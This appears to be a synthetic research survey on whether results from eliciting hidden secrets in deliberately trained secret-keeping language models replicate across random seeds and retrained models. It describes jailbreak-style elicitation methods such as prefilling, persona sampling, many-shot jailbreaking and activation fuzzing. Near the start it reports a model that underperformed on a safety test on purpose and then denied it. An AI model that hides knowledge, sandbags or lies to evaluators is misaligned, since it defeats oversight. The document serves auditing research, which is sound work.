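# Reproducibility of secret-elicitation results across retrained model organisms and random seeds

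## Secret-keeping test models and what it means for a result to replicate

Secret elicitation is the study of how to uncover knowledge that a language model has but does not reveal. Models in ordinary use are poor test cases because nobody knows for certain what they withhold, so nobody can check whether an answer is right. Researchers therefore train an open language model to keep a particular secret and deny having it, then measure which methods uncover the secret. They call a model with a deliberately added flaw or secret a model organism.

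Concern about whether language models are honest motivates this work. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) cites reports that commercial models already withhold information. In one, OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety test and then denied it.

Most results in this field rest on one training run per secret. Training involves chance, so a second run of the same procedure gives different weights, and an elicitation method that works on one set may work less well on the other. A published success rate might therefore hold for the training procedure in general or only for the particular weights tested. Replication is needed to find out which, and how much is needed depends on the claim.

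### How an elicitation experiment runs

The simplest test model in the October 2025 paper by Cywiński and colleagues plays a version of the board game Taboo. The researchers implant the secret word "gold" by training a model on conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly. The word never appears in the data, so the model has to infer it. The same training run includes conversations in which a user demands the word and the assistant declines, to teach the model concealment.

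The researchers then send prompts to the finished model and apply an elicitation method. They give the method's output to an auditor, in this case a small language model (Gemma 3 4B), tell it only that there is a secret word, and allow it one guess. The elicitation success rate is the share of trials in which the guess is correct.

That rate means little without a baseline, in which the auditor sees only the prompt and the model's reply. On ordinary requests for a hint, the baseline auditor named the Taboo word 42% of the time, since good hints give a word away. With the logit lens, which reads words off the model's internal activations, the auditor named it 84% of the time. When the same readout came from the untuned base model, the rate fell to 19%, below the baseline, so the useful signal had to come from the fine-tuning.

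The paper's direct set consists of prompts that ask for the secret outright, which the model usually refuses to answer. On this set, the Taboo baseline was 1.1% and the best method reached 7.2%.

Some of the methods are black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs:

- Adversarial prompting tries to trick the model into stating the secret.
- Prefilling supplies the opening of the model's own answer ("My secret is:") and lets the model complete it.
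- User persona sampling has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where the trained refusals may not apply.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant gives secrets away.
- High-temperature sampling makes the model's choice of words more random.

White-box methods read or change the model's internal activations:

- The logit lens turns the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would predict from that layer.
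- Activation-token similarity lists the vocabulary items whose stored vectors lie closest to an activation.
- Sparse autoencoders break activations into a small number of interpretable features, and the auditor receives descriptions of them or the tokens nearest to them.
- Fuzzing adds random noise to the activations in the hope of disrupting the concealment.

### The three families

| Family | Secret | Base model | Examples teaching the secret | Examples teaching concealment | Auditor's task |
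|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | One word: "gold", "moon" or "cloud" | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 | One open guess |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 | Five open guesses; the closest one counts |
| User Gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 | One choice of two |

More capable language models wrote all of this training data. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many conversational turns of ordinary chat from Alpaca, a public dataset, as there were in the secret-teaching data.

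The Secret Side Constraint model receives a normal question and an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance. The instruction might be to answer in Polish, as a telegram or without contractions. The model must follow it and never reveal it. A User Gender model learns from questions such as how much iron the user needs each day, with answers that fit only a woman or only a man. It also learns to decline to answer "What is my gender?". The researchers added 75 of its 225 concealment examples late, after they noticed the model confusing questions about the user's gender with questions about its own.

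Prefilling and user persona sampling both exceeded 95% on the direct prompts for Secret Side Constraint and User Gender, but stayed below 8% for Taboo. These percentages are not fully comparable. Random guessing scores 50% on User Gender, while the Secret Side Constraint figure is GPT-4's rating of how closely the best of five guesses matches the instruction, not a share of correct answers. The type of secret also varies with the base model, since only Secret Side Constraint uses Llama. When a method does well on one family and badly on another, readers cannot determine from the benchmark how much of the gap is due to the secret and how much to the base model.

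Taboo is the oldest of the three. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in May 2025 with 20 models, each with its own secret word drawn from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training conversations under instructions never to use the word, and the simulated user never guessed it, because a correct guess would have put the word into the data. The training data contained hints and denials of wrong guesses but no demands for the word and no refusals, yet asking the models directly for their word never worked. The main measure was the share of models whose word a method recovered at least once in ten attempts. Having another language model guess from the hints scored 95%. Prefilling the answer scored 70% after three turns of play and 15% with no play beforehand.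 The logit lens scored 35% with one guess per attempt and 75% with five.

Cywiński and colleagues presented Taboo as easier to replicate than earlier model organisms because it works with smaller models and needs no large synthetic dataset. This is a fair point about the resources needed for training, but it does not mean that anyone had trained two models on the same secret word and compared them.

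### Adapters, seeds and what a single run leaves open

The researchers make each of these models by freezing a base model and training a small add-on, called an adapter, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In place of a large weight matrix W in the base model, the fine-tuned model uses W + (α/r)·BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension, and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only B and A. The October Taboo models use r = 16 and α = 32, while the May models used a rank of 8, a smaller batch size and up to ten passes through the data instead of three. A recipe is everything that specifies training except chance (base model, data, method and settings), so "the Taboo model" refers to at least two recipes.

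The seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the random parts of training. In the usual set-up, A begins as random values and B as zeros, so the adapter does nothing at first, but the seed has already determined where learning starts. It also determines the order of the training examples. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which concerns an image-evaluation contest and not secrets, lists what a new seed changed in one adapter set-up: the adapter's initial weights, the data order, the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and the generator's state. The model saw the same examples whatever the seed. Two of the runs on 2,000 examples had identical test scores but disagreed on 17 test items. Two runs with equal success rates may therefore fail on different prompts.

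Cywiński and colleagues list as a limitation that the secret knowledge in their models comes from a single supervised fine-tuning run. They say this may be unrealistic, because secrets that arise over a long training pipeline may be harder to find. Relying on a single run also matters for replication. The October Taboo results average over three words and the May results over 20, but both use only one model per word. In May, the logit lens's top guess was right at least once for seven of the 20 models. The other 13 may have had harder words or unlucky training runs, and it is impossible to tell which with only one model per word.

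### The steps of replication

Computing has several conflicting sets of terms for repeating an experiment. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), uses "reproducibility" when an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' materials and "replicability" when the group gets it with materials it developed itself. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme run by the NeurIPS conference, calls work "replicable" when it uses the same analysis on different data. Someone who regenerates the Taboo conversations with the original code has replicated the result in the NeurIPS sense but not in ACM's.

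The scheme in *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) is more helpful here because it separates the random factors, the materials, and the fixed conditions of an experiment, any of which a repeat can change. The steps below follow the same idea, and each changes more than the last.

In a re-evaluation, the replicator downloads the released weights and scores them again without changing the model. If the new score matches the original, the result is a stable property of those weights under that test. If it doesn't, the problem is in the measurement (a different prompt template, auditor or judge, or too few samples), and there is no reason yet to discuss training. How close the match should be depends on the protocol. The May paper used deterministic decoding with a fixed seed, so a rerun should agree almost exactly, and agreement shows little more than that the code works. For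 most methods in the October paper, the researchers sampled replies at random, ten per prompt for Taboo and User Gender, so some variation is normal.

In a seed replication, researchers retrain the model with the same recipe and dataset but a different random seed. Getting the same result again indicates that it comes from the recipe rather than from chance in one run. If the result does not recur even though the new model has learned its secret and hides it, this indicates that the original result depended on random factors. One extra run is not enough to show how much results vary between runs.

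Re-evaluation has to come first because variation between runs of the same model looks like variation between retrained models. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a comparison of robot-control models, measured both. Twelve times, the experimenters ran the same trained model twice on the same ten object placements, and the outcome on any single placement was only weakly repeatable. Four training seeds of one type of model, ACT, differed no more than chance would explain, while seeds of another, SmolVLA, did differ in whether the arm started moving at all. The repeat tests were needed to tell these two cases apart.

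The next kind of replication regenerates the data with the same pipeline. Seed replication reuses the same 300 Taboo conversations, including any accidental patterns in them, such as a recurring hint. The May pipeline drew a hint style at random from 11 categories for each conversation, so rerunning it would produce different text throughout. If the result still holds, it does not depend on particular sentences. Otherwise, some feature of the original dataset made the secret easier or harder to find, which seems a real possibility with so few examples.

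The closest evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models to show harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations. Replacing externally sourced training data with synthetic data, while holding the strength of the quirk constant, generally made the quirk harder to detect with interpretability tools. However, this meant switching to a different pipeline, which is a larger change than regenerating the data with the same one.

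Changing the data mix or the hyperparameters changes the recipe. If the result still holds, the claim extends to similar recipes, while a failure shows a limit to how far it generalizes without overturning the result for the original recipe. For example, after Taboo's creators mixed ordinary chat into its training data, white-box methods lost most of their effectiveness on direct prompts. Replacing the training method also belongs at this step. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 released models with a different method and found that the logit lens's success varied with how well each model had kept its general abilities.

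Trying a new secret tests whether a method works only for a particular word or attribute. For Taboo and User Gender, this requires a new training run, so a replicator who trains one model on "river" and gets a worse result than for "gold" cannot tell whether the word or the training run caused the difference. Training more than one model on each word would help separate the two effects. In Secret Side Constraint, the secret is in the prompt, so researchers can try new instructions on the same weights. The October paper tested instructions that were absent from training.

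A new base model is the largest change of the six. If a method still works after this change, that is the best evidence that it exploits something general about how networks store information they don't output. Failure is hard to interpret because white-box methods need settings specific to one network. Cywiński and colleagues read layer 32 for Taboo and layer 23 for User Gender, choosing both by trial. For Secret Side Constraint they read layer 50, the only layer with a public sparse autoencoder. A method may fail on another network only because it reads the wrong layer. Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable quirks and sometimes left the ranking mostly unchanged.

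### Which claim needs which step

Not every claim needs every step. The principle in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) is that running the same code on the same data supports a hypothesis about that code and that data, while a new implementation on new data supports a general one. Applied to secret elicitation, it gives roughly this:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "This method found this model's secret" | One model, a baseline, and enough trials to exclude lucky guesses |
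| "Method A beats method B on these released weights" | Re-evaluation with the same prompts and auditor |
| "A beats B on models trained this way" | Several seed replications with both methods scored on each; regenerated data as well, if "this way" means the pipeline |
| "A beats B on models that keep secrets" | New secrets, recipes and base models, with several runs of each |

The claim in the top row is an existence claim, so further training runs cannot overturn it. If prefilling brought "female" out of a particular model far more often than chance, that remains true whatever happens with the next model. Restating a result as a claim from a lower row requires new evidence. On the direct Taboo prompts, for example, user persona sampling scored 7.2% and prefilling 4.3%, but those scores come from three models. Whether the order would hold for three newly trained models is unknown, and a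 gap of three points gives little reason for confidence. On Secret Side Constraint, prefilling scored 96% against a baseline of 13%. It would be surprising if a new seed reversed that, though this is a guess based on the size of the gap.

A replicator also has to decide beforehand what counts as the same result. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) distinguishes outcome reproducibility, where the numbers must be the same or adequately similar, from interpretation reproducibility, where only the conclusion has to hold. On the original Taboo model, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate from 42% to 84%. If it raised the rate from 30% to 60% on a retrained model (these figures are invented), the result would fail a strict test of outcome reproducibility but pass a test of interpretation reproducibility. The conclusion is usually what matters when choosing between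 methods, but the number matters when quoting a success rate in a safety argument.

### The case for fixed test models

Much useful work never goes beyond the second row of the table, which is fine because a benchmark is useful when every group tests its methods on the same models. If each group trained its own Taboo models, a better score might come from a better method or from an easier model, and readers couldn't tell which. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MultiBERTs* that sharing the weights of BERT, an influential early language model, keeps the compute needed for experiments low and lets studies be compared directly.

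Researchers already use the secret-keeping models to test new methods. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations and tested them on all three families. Their method scored 21% on Taboo, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and 59% against 52% on Secret Side Constraint. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method for recovering what a model learned from fine-tuning. The method surfaced related words such as "selfies" and "photographers" from a Taboo model whose secret word was "smile".

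Using the same weights is not enough to make a comparison fair. Karvonen and colleagues took their baseline figures from the October paper without rerunning them. They describe Taboo as a set of 20 models, while the October figures average over three words, so readers should check that both numbers refer to the same weights. The auditing also differs, since their model answers a question directly, while the earlier method passes a list of tokens to a small auditor that has to pick one. The gap on Taboo is large enough that these differences need not explain it, but they are more of a concern for the seven-point gap on Secret Side Constraint.

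A fixed model cannot stand in for the recipe that produced it. Sellam and colleagues call the model the artifact and the recipe the procedure, and they warn that observations about one artifact do not carry over to the procedure. Szablewski and colleagues go further and advise benchmark builders not to treat any single model's result as meaningful on its own. That advice is too strong for existence claims but sound for ranking methods.

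Benchmark builders can release several models trained with different seeds, so that later studies share the same models and can still generalize beyond one of them. Sellam and colleagues did this with 25 BERT models, each of which took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The Gemma-based secret-keepers need far less compute, because Cywiński and colleagues trained them on a single graphics processor, though they used four for Secret Side Constraint.

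## Retraining the same secret with a new seed

Retraining with a new seed is the smallest change that produces a new model. How much the new model differs from the original depends on what the seed controls, which varies between training scripts, and on hardware randomness that no seed controls.

### What the seed decides

Because B starts at zero, the random values in A determine which parts of a layer's input activations the first update can use. If x is the input activations and g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, the gradient for B is (α/r)·g(Ax)ᵀ, and the gradient for A is (α/r)·Bᵀgxᵀ, which is zero while B is zero. The first update therefore changes only B, and it can use only the information about x that Ax preserves. In the October Taboo models, Ax preserves 16 random directions out of several thousand. The restriction loosens once B is nonzero and A starts to change,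 but the first updates in runs with different seeds use different parts of the same activations.

The seed also determines, through the data order, which hints and refusals share an update when a Taboo model trains, and whether the refusals come mostly early or late. Dropout adds more randomness only if the training recipe uses it, as *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* did at a rate of 5%.

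Some scripts use the same seed to choose the data, for instance when they draw a random subset or split off a validation set. Changing the seed then also changes the dataset, so the experiment is no longer a seed replication. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* avoided this by shuffling its 3,000 training items once and always taking the first 2,000, 2,348 or 2,600 of that fixed list. For Taboo, the risk is in the ordinary chat from Alpaca. A replicator should draw those turns once, save them and reuse the file for every seed.

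A script can also ignore the seed by accident. If it attaches the adapter before setting the seed, the initial values of A depend on whatever state the random number generator was in. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on small models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, mostly with 15 seeds per set-up. They set the seed before building the model and gave the batch order its own generator.

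### What the seed leaves to the hardware

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of threads, and for some operations it adds the partial sums in a different order each time. Because each update builds on the last, these tiny differences can grow over hundreds of steps until the model gives different answers.

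Alderete and colleagues retrained two of their models with the same seed and settings, using a later version of their code that added only logging. The retrained fully fine-tuned model gave log-probabilities identical to the original's on all 1,709 test prompts. The retrained LoRA model gave a different label from the original on 132 of them, or 7.7%. One rerun of each kind isn't enough to show that LoRA is less repeatable in general, and Alderete and colleagues warn that neither method guarantees an identical rerun.

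For comparison, adapters in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 test items. The two figures are not directly comparable, because those adapters answered about 96% of items correctly, which limited how often they could disagree. They still suggest that hardware noise can be large enough to matter next to the effect of a new seed.

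PyTorch, which Alderete and colleagues used, has a deterministic mode that fixes the order of such operations. On their set-up, it made training exactly repeatable with no added overhead, but the runs diverged from those trained without it within the first few steps. A replicator who switches it on will therefore not recover a model trained without it, even with the original seed. The new model is still useful as another sample of what the training recipe produces, provided that all the runs in a comparison use the same mode.

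### How to run a seed replication

The replicator first holds everything except the seed constant: the exact training file, base model version, hyperparameters, software versions and number of steps. How an interrupted run resumes also matters. One of the original adapters in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* came from sessions that restarted the shuffled data each time they resumed, so the paper does not treat it as a controlled run.

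The next step is to train with several new seeds and to repeat one seed without changing anything. Runs with different seeds vary because of both the seed and hardware noise, while runs with the same seed vary only because of the noise. If the repeated runs differ about as much as runs with different seeds, the seed explains little of the variation. This distinction helps identify the cause, but it doesn't matter for whether a freshly trained model would behave like the published one, because anyone who retrains gets both sources of variation.

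If the spread is large, using separate seeds for initialization and data order can show where it comes from. The example design below also uses the data-order seed for dropout.

| Runs | Seed for initial A | Seed for data order | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and repeat | 1 | 1 | Hardware noise |
| New initializations | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Initial A, plus hardware noise |
| New orders | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Data order and dropout, plus hardware noise |
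| New seeds throughout | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | Everything that a normal seed replication changes |

This layout can miss problem combinations, such as an initialization that goes wrong only with a particular data order. A full grid of three initializations by three data orders would take nine runs and catch some of these.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of models trained by reinforcement learning, separates the sources of variation more finely. Its retraining seed changes a whole run, including the order of the prompts. An "execution configuration" changes the low-level arithmetic while the seed stays fixed. A "continuation key" changes the random sampling after the experimenters restore a half-trained model with its complete training state. A researcher could apply the same method to a secret-keeping model by restoring a checkpoint from the middle of training and reshuffling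 the remaining examples several times. If the finished models no longer diverge, the outcome was already settled at that checkpoint.

Hardware can also confound a comparison between two training recipes. If each recipe is trained on a different machine, any difference between the machines can look like a difference between the recipes. Alderete and colleagues assigned runs to machines by seed, so both recipes in each comparison ran on the same machine.

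### Why elicitation can vary when the hints do not

Two Taboo models may give equally good hints and refuse equally reliably but still differ in how easily the secret word can be elicited, because the training loss has no term for what elicitation measures. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log p over the words of the target replies, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next word. For Taboo, these replies are hints and refusals. Elicitation scores are computed from the continuation of "My secret is:", a turn in the user's voice, or the activations at layer 32.

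The loss also becomes insensitive once the model behaves correctly. Suppose one run gives the opening word of a refusal a probability of 99% and another gives it 99.9%. Their losses on that word are 0.010 and 0.001, a difference that would vanish in a training log. In logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, the refusal leads all alternatives combined by 4.6 in the first run and by 6.9 in the second. An attack strong enough to shift the balance by 5 logits would break the first model and fail on the second. (The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any model trained this way.)

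The training loss does not determine the form in which a model stores its secret. One run might produce a model that represents "gold" as a single concept, active whenever the game is being played. Another might produce a model with a loose set of associations (metal, rings, first place) that lead to equally good hints. The logit lens would show the word itself in the first model and perhaps only related words in the second. Similarly, a User Gender model could represent the fact that its user is a woman, or it could have learned a collection of habits about iron intake and clothing sizes. Nobody appears to have compared two models trained on the same secret to see whether this happens.

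Refusals may also make elicitation results vary between training runs. Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results of white-box methods on direct prompts by noting that a model can refuse without consulting its secret. The secret is then present in the activations for only a fraction of the replies. That fraction could easily depend on the training run, since a refusal scores the same whether or not the model retrieves the word first.

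The first version of their paper also attributes prefilling's poor results on Taboo to the training, which strongly suppressed the English secret word. Asking for the word in another language, or also adding noise to the activations, noticeably raised the success rate. The training data did not specify how strongly the model should suppress the word.

### A worked example with logits

A small difference between runs can become a large one when the model must output a single word. For example, on one prefilled prompt, the secret word might compete with a single rival, such as the first word of a refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that D, the secret word's logit minus the rival's, is normally distributed across seeds with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

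At temperature 0, the model always produces the word with the higher logit, so a run reveals the secret every time if D is above zero and never otherwise. The share of runs with D above zero is Φ(0.5/1) ≈ 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A researcher who trains only one model will report 100% or 0% for this prompt, although the rate for the recipe is about 69%. Asking the same model again does not help, because the answer never changes.

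Sampling at temperature 1 reduces the effect of the seed. The model then picks the secret word with probability 1/(1 + e^−D), which is 62% for a run with D = 0.5 and 38% for one with D = −0.5. Averaged over all seeds, the rate is about 60%. The standard deviation between runs is about 20 percentage points, compared with 46 at temperature 0. Cywiński and colleagues sampled most replies at temperature 1 but scored the prefilling methods at temperature 0, so the prefilling scores may depend more on the choice of seed than the other scores do.

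How much averaging over a benchmark's prompts reduces the spread between seeds depends on whether a new seed affects each prompt independently. If a new seed moved D independently on each of 100 prompts, the standard deviation of the average would fall from 46 points to 4.6. If it shifted D by the same amount on every prompt, and the prompts were otherwise alike, averaging would not reduce the spread. Real models presumably fall between these cases. A seed that changes how strongly a model suppresses its word would probably move D in the same direction on most prompts, so averaging would help less. A replicator can check this by comparing how D changes on each prompt when the seed changes.

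### No direct measurement so far

As of October 2026, a limited search had found no study that trains the same secret into models using several seeds and reports elicitation success for each model. The search did not separately cover work on Taboo, hidden objectives (goals that a model pursues and conceals), sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or password-locked models (which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password), so such a study may exist in one of those literatures.

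In the nearest work on model organisms, Wang, Bau and Wallace switched the training method and Szablewski and colleagues switched the data pipeline, so neither varied only the seed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* studies a more closely related behaviour, whether models disclose their failures. It reports that disclosure is unstable under reinforcement learning, and it treats each training run as one observation, however many prompts and replies the run supplies. However, admitting a failure is a different behaviour from keeping a secret word, and reinforcement learning adds randomness that supervised fine-tuning lacks, because the model generates its own data during training.

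### Indirect evidence from other fine-tuning

The remaining evidence comes from models with no secret. It shows how large seed effects can be and which kinds of behaviour they can affect, but it cannot provide an error bar for a Taboo score.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks trying to raise their benchmark score with five new datasets before they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. The scores for three seeds were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting.

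They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7. The three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4, so the ratio is nearer 2.5. Both ratios depend heavily on one bad run out of three.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators, with more runs. It used 25 training seeds and ten rounds of sampling from each model. Retraining changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model did. An error bar based only on repeated sampling would have left out most of the variation.

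All three Greek models reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to. But the weak run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and it scored 35.6 on logic problems, compared with 56.2 and 54.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed for one of the models cut the share of true statements it recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change for the other two kinds of statement. They attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown". A moderate shift in a default can have this effect when many answers lie close to the boundary, as in the logit example.

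The safety classifiers of Alderete and colleagues show the same pattern with many more seeds. On test prompts like those in training, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 to 2.0 points. The researchers also tested the models on harmless but dangerous-looking prompts from a different dataset. The share flagged as unsafe had a standard deviation of 8.8 to 19.6 points. One LoRA set-up flagged 37.9% of these prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points, so a single run could have made the model look cautious or fairly relaxed. Alderete and colleagues conclude that one run's rate is a poor estimate for the set-up.

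This result is probably the most relevant to secret elicitation, since prefilled answers and invented user turns also lie outside the training data. By the same reasoning, refusals on direct prompts should vary less, because the training includes demands for the secret. However, the classifiers have only 400 million parameters, and their flags are a rough proxy for a chat model's refusals.

A robot-control model showed a similar split between starting a task and doing it well. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, four seeds of SmolVLA, each trained on 200 demonstrations, failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts. Once the arm had started, it succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. These rates did not differ detectably between seeds, but the counts are too small to rule out a real difference. A secret-keeper similarly either refuses or begins to answer. If training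 randomness mainly affects whether it refuses, average elicitation success will vary between training runs even when every model has learned its secret equally well.

The seed can also determine whether training succeeds or fails completely. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to classify reviews as positive or negative. With clean training labels, three seeds scored between 94.0% and 94.5% accuracy. With 40% of the labels flipped, the same seeds scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The paper attributes this spread to the noise bringing training close to a critical threshold, where initialization and data order can determine whether it succeeds.

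Taboo datasets don't have flipped labels, so a collapse of this kind would be surprising there. Still, the same seeds can give similar results under one recipe and very different results under another, so the seed spread for one secret-keeping recipe is a poor guide to the spread for the next. Milder changes also affect the spread. When Alderete and colleagues cut the LoRA learning rate to a quarter in one set-up, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

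Some evidence suggests that white-box readings may be steadier. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) retrained small models of artificial worlds, including the board game Othello, with two more seeds each. The skill scores of probes, simple readers trained on a model's activations, had a standard deviation of at most 0.004 between seeds. The results of editing the activations varied more. In one case, the three models scored nearly the same on the main measure of editing (0.62 ± 0.03), but the fidelity of the edits ranged from 0.40 to 0.59.

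This reassurance applies only partly to the logit lens. Researchers fit a new probe to each model, so the probe can detect the information wherever training has put it, but the logit lens always uses the model's own output matrix and a layer that the researchers chose beforehand.

A similar caution applies to measures of how alike two networks are. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* used CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, to compare clean models trained with different seeds. The lowest score was 0.890, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 between clean and noise-trained models. But CKA ignores rotations, and a rotation can move a secret out of the direction that the logit lens reads. In practice the runs share a base model and a small adapter, which should keep large rotations rare.

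Even which seeds seem "easy" may depend on the test. *The FID Lottery* tuned one generation setting separately for each model, which halved the spread between training seeds and moved 8 of the 25 seeds at least five places in the ranking. Likewise, a Taboo model whose secret seems unusually hard to elicit at layer 32 might be average when tested at its own best layer.

Large effects tend to survive retraining with new seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, the error rate with the original seed fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 items. The drop from 2,000 to 2,348 items was statistically significant across test items. With three new seeds per size, the average error rate was flat at about 4%, and the apparent benefit of more data disappeared. The benefit of fine-tuning remained, since every new run had an error rate between 3.7% and 4.5%, compared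 with 6.2% for the best prompt without fine-tuning.

### What extra seeds cost

Compute is a weak reason not to retrain the smaller secret-keeping models with several seeds. The first version of the paper by Cywiński and colleagues reportedly gives a training time of about 10.5 minutes for one Taboo model, so ten seeds for one word would take about an hour and three quarters. The 70-billion-parameter Secret Side Constraint model reportedly took about 8 hours to train on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, so ten seeds would take about 320 GPU-hours.

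Both timings come from before the researchers mixed ordinary chat into the training data. If training time grows in proportion to the number of turns, ten times as much chat could bring a Taboo run to nearly two hours. This is a rough guess, since chat turns and hints differ in length.

Scoring also takes time. The Taboo test has two sets of 1,000 prompt-response pairs for each model, and a full replication runs every elicitation method and the auditor on each new set of weights. For a model that trains in minutes, scoring may well take longer than training.

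Other groups have run seed studies on modest budgets. Alderete and colleagues' whole project, including more than 100 training runs of their small models, took 109 GPU-hours on rented consumer graphics cards and cost $88.60. The twelve retrainings in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* used a 7-billion-parameter model on two older 16 GB cards in hosted notebooks.

On the original timings, training ten Secret Side Constraint models would take 320 GPU-hours, enough for about 1,800 Taboo runs. Taboo is therefore the natural choice for a first seed study, although the results would not establish how much Secret Side Constraint models vary across seeds.

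## Changing the data mix: how the Taboo result changed within a month

The clearest documented case of a training change altering an elicitation result comes from two versions of one paper. Cywiński and colleagues posted the first version of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* on 1 October 2025 and the second on 31 October. In between, they mixed ordinary chat into the Taboo training data and retrained the models. When a prompt directly demanded the secret word, white-box methods were the best way to get it from the first models, but they and every other method tested rarely worked on the retrained ones.

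### What the two versions report

In the first version, prefilling and user persona sampling did best on Secret Side Constraint and User Gender, and white-box methods did best on Taboo. In the second, prefill-based methods led in all three families. User persona sampling is prefill-based because it starts a turn for the model to finish. But on Taboo, the leading method succeeded in only 7.17% of trials.

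Cywiński and colleagues explain the reversed ranking in a footnote. For their earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated chat. The models therefore learned activation patterns biased toward their secrets, which made white-box methods "unrealistically effective" on Taboo. The footnote gives no figures and the new results tables leave out the old scores, so the revision doesn't show how many points each method lost.

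These are the auditor's success rates on the retrained Taboo models, averaged over the words "gold", "moon" and "flag":

| What the auditor receives besides the prompt and reply | Hint prompts | Hint prompts, readout from the untuned base model | Direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 42.1% | 42.1% | 1.10% |
| Logit lens tokens | 84.0% | 19.4% | 4.13% |
| Activation-token similarity | 85.1% | 29.9% | 2.80% |
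| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 62.4% | 19.0% | 1.43% |
| Sparse autoencoder tokens | 84.7% | 8.9% | 2.87% |
| Reply under added noise (fuzzing) | – | – | 1.40% |
| High-temperature reply | – | – | 1.57% |
| Many-shot jailbreak | – | – | 1.53% |
| Prefilled answer | – | – | 4.33% |
| Prefilled answer with added noise | – | – | 4.67% |
| User persona sampling | – | – | 7.17% |

Each direct score is an average over 3,000 trials, 1,000 on each of three models. The logit lens's 4.13% is about 124 correct guesses, compared with 130 for prefilling and 33 for the baseline. A difference of six guesses is too small to rank prefilling above the logit lens. The averages could also hide large differences between words, since 130 correct guesses spread evenly over the three models would give the same average as 13% on one word and none on the other two.

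The gap between 84% and 4% for the logit lens arises partly because the auditor's task is easier on hint prompts. The auditor receives the 100 most probable tokens and can use the hint to choose among them. If the hint is about Olympic medals, for example, it can pick "gold". A refusal to a direct prompt gives it no such clue. A low score on direct prompts could therefore mean that the word was missing from the list or that a small auditor overlooked it, and the success rate doesn't show which.

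The auditor's instructions also say that the tokens are often the secret word itself and that the auditor should rely on them when the reply is uninformative. The readouts from the base model probably pushed the score below the baseline because the auditor relied on tokens unrelated to the secret.

### Signs of the earlier models in the revised paper

The revised paper's description of prefilling does not match all of its results. In an appendix, Cywiński and colleagues call prefilling with added noise highly effective on Taboo, but in the main results, noise raises the prefilling score only from 4.33% to 4.67%. On the validation prompts, all ten candidate prefixes scored 0.0% without noise, and the best score with noise was 2.0%. The description may be left over from the first models. If so, prefilling with noise also became much less effective after the retraining, and the drop would not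 be limited to white-box methods.

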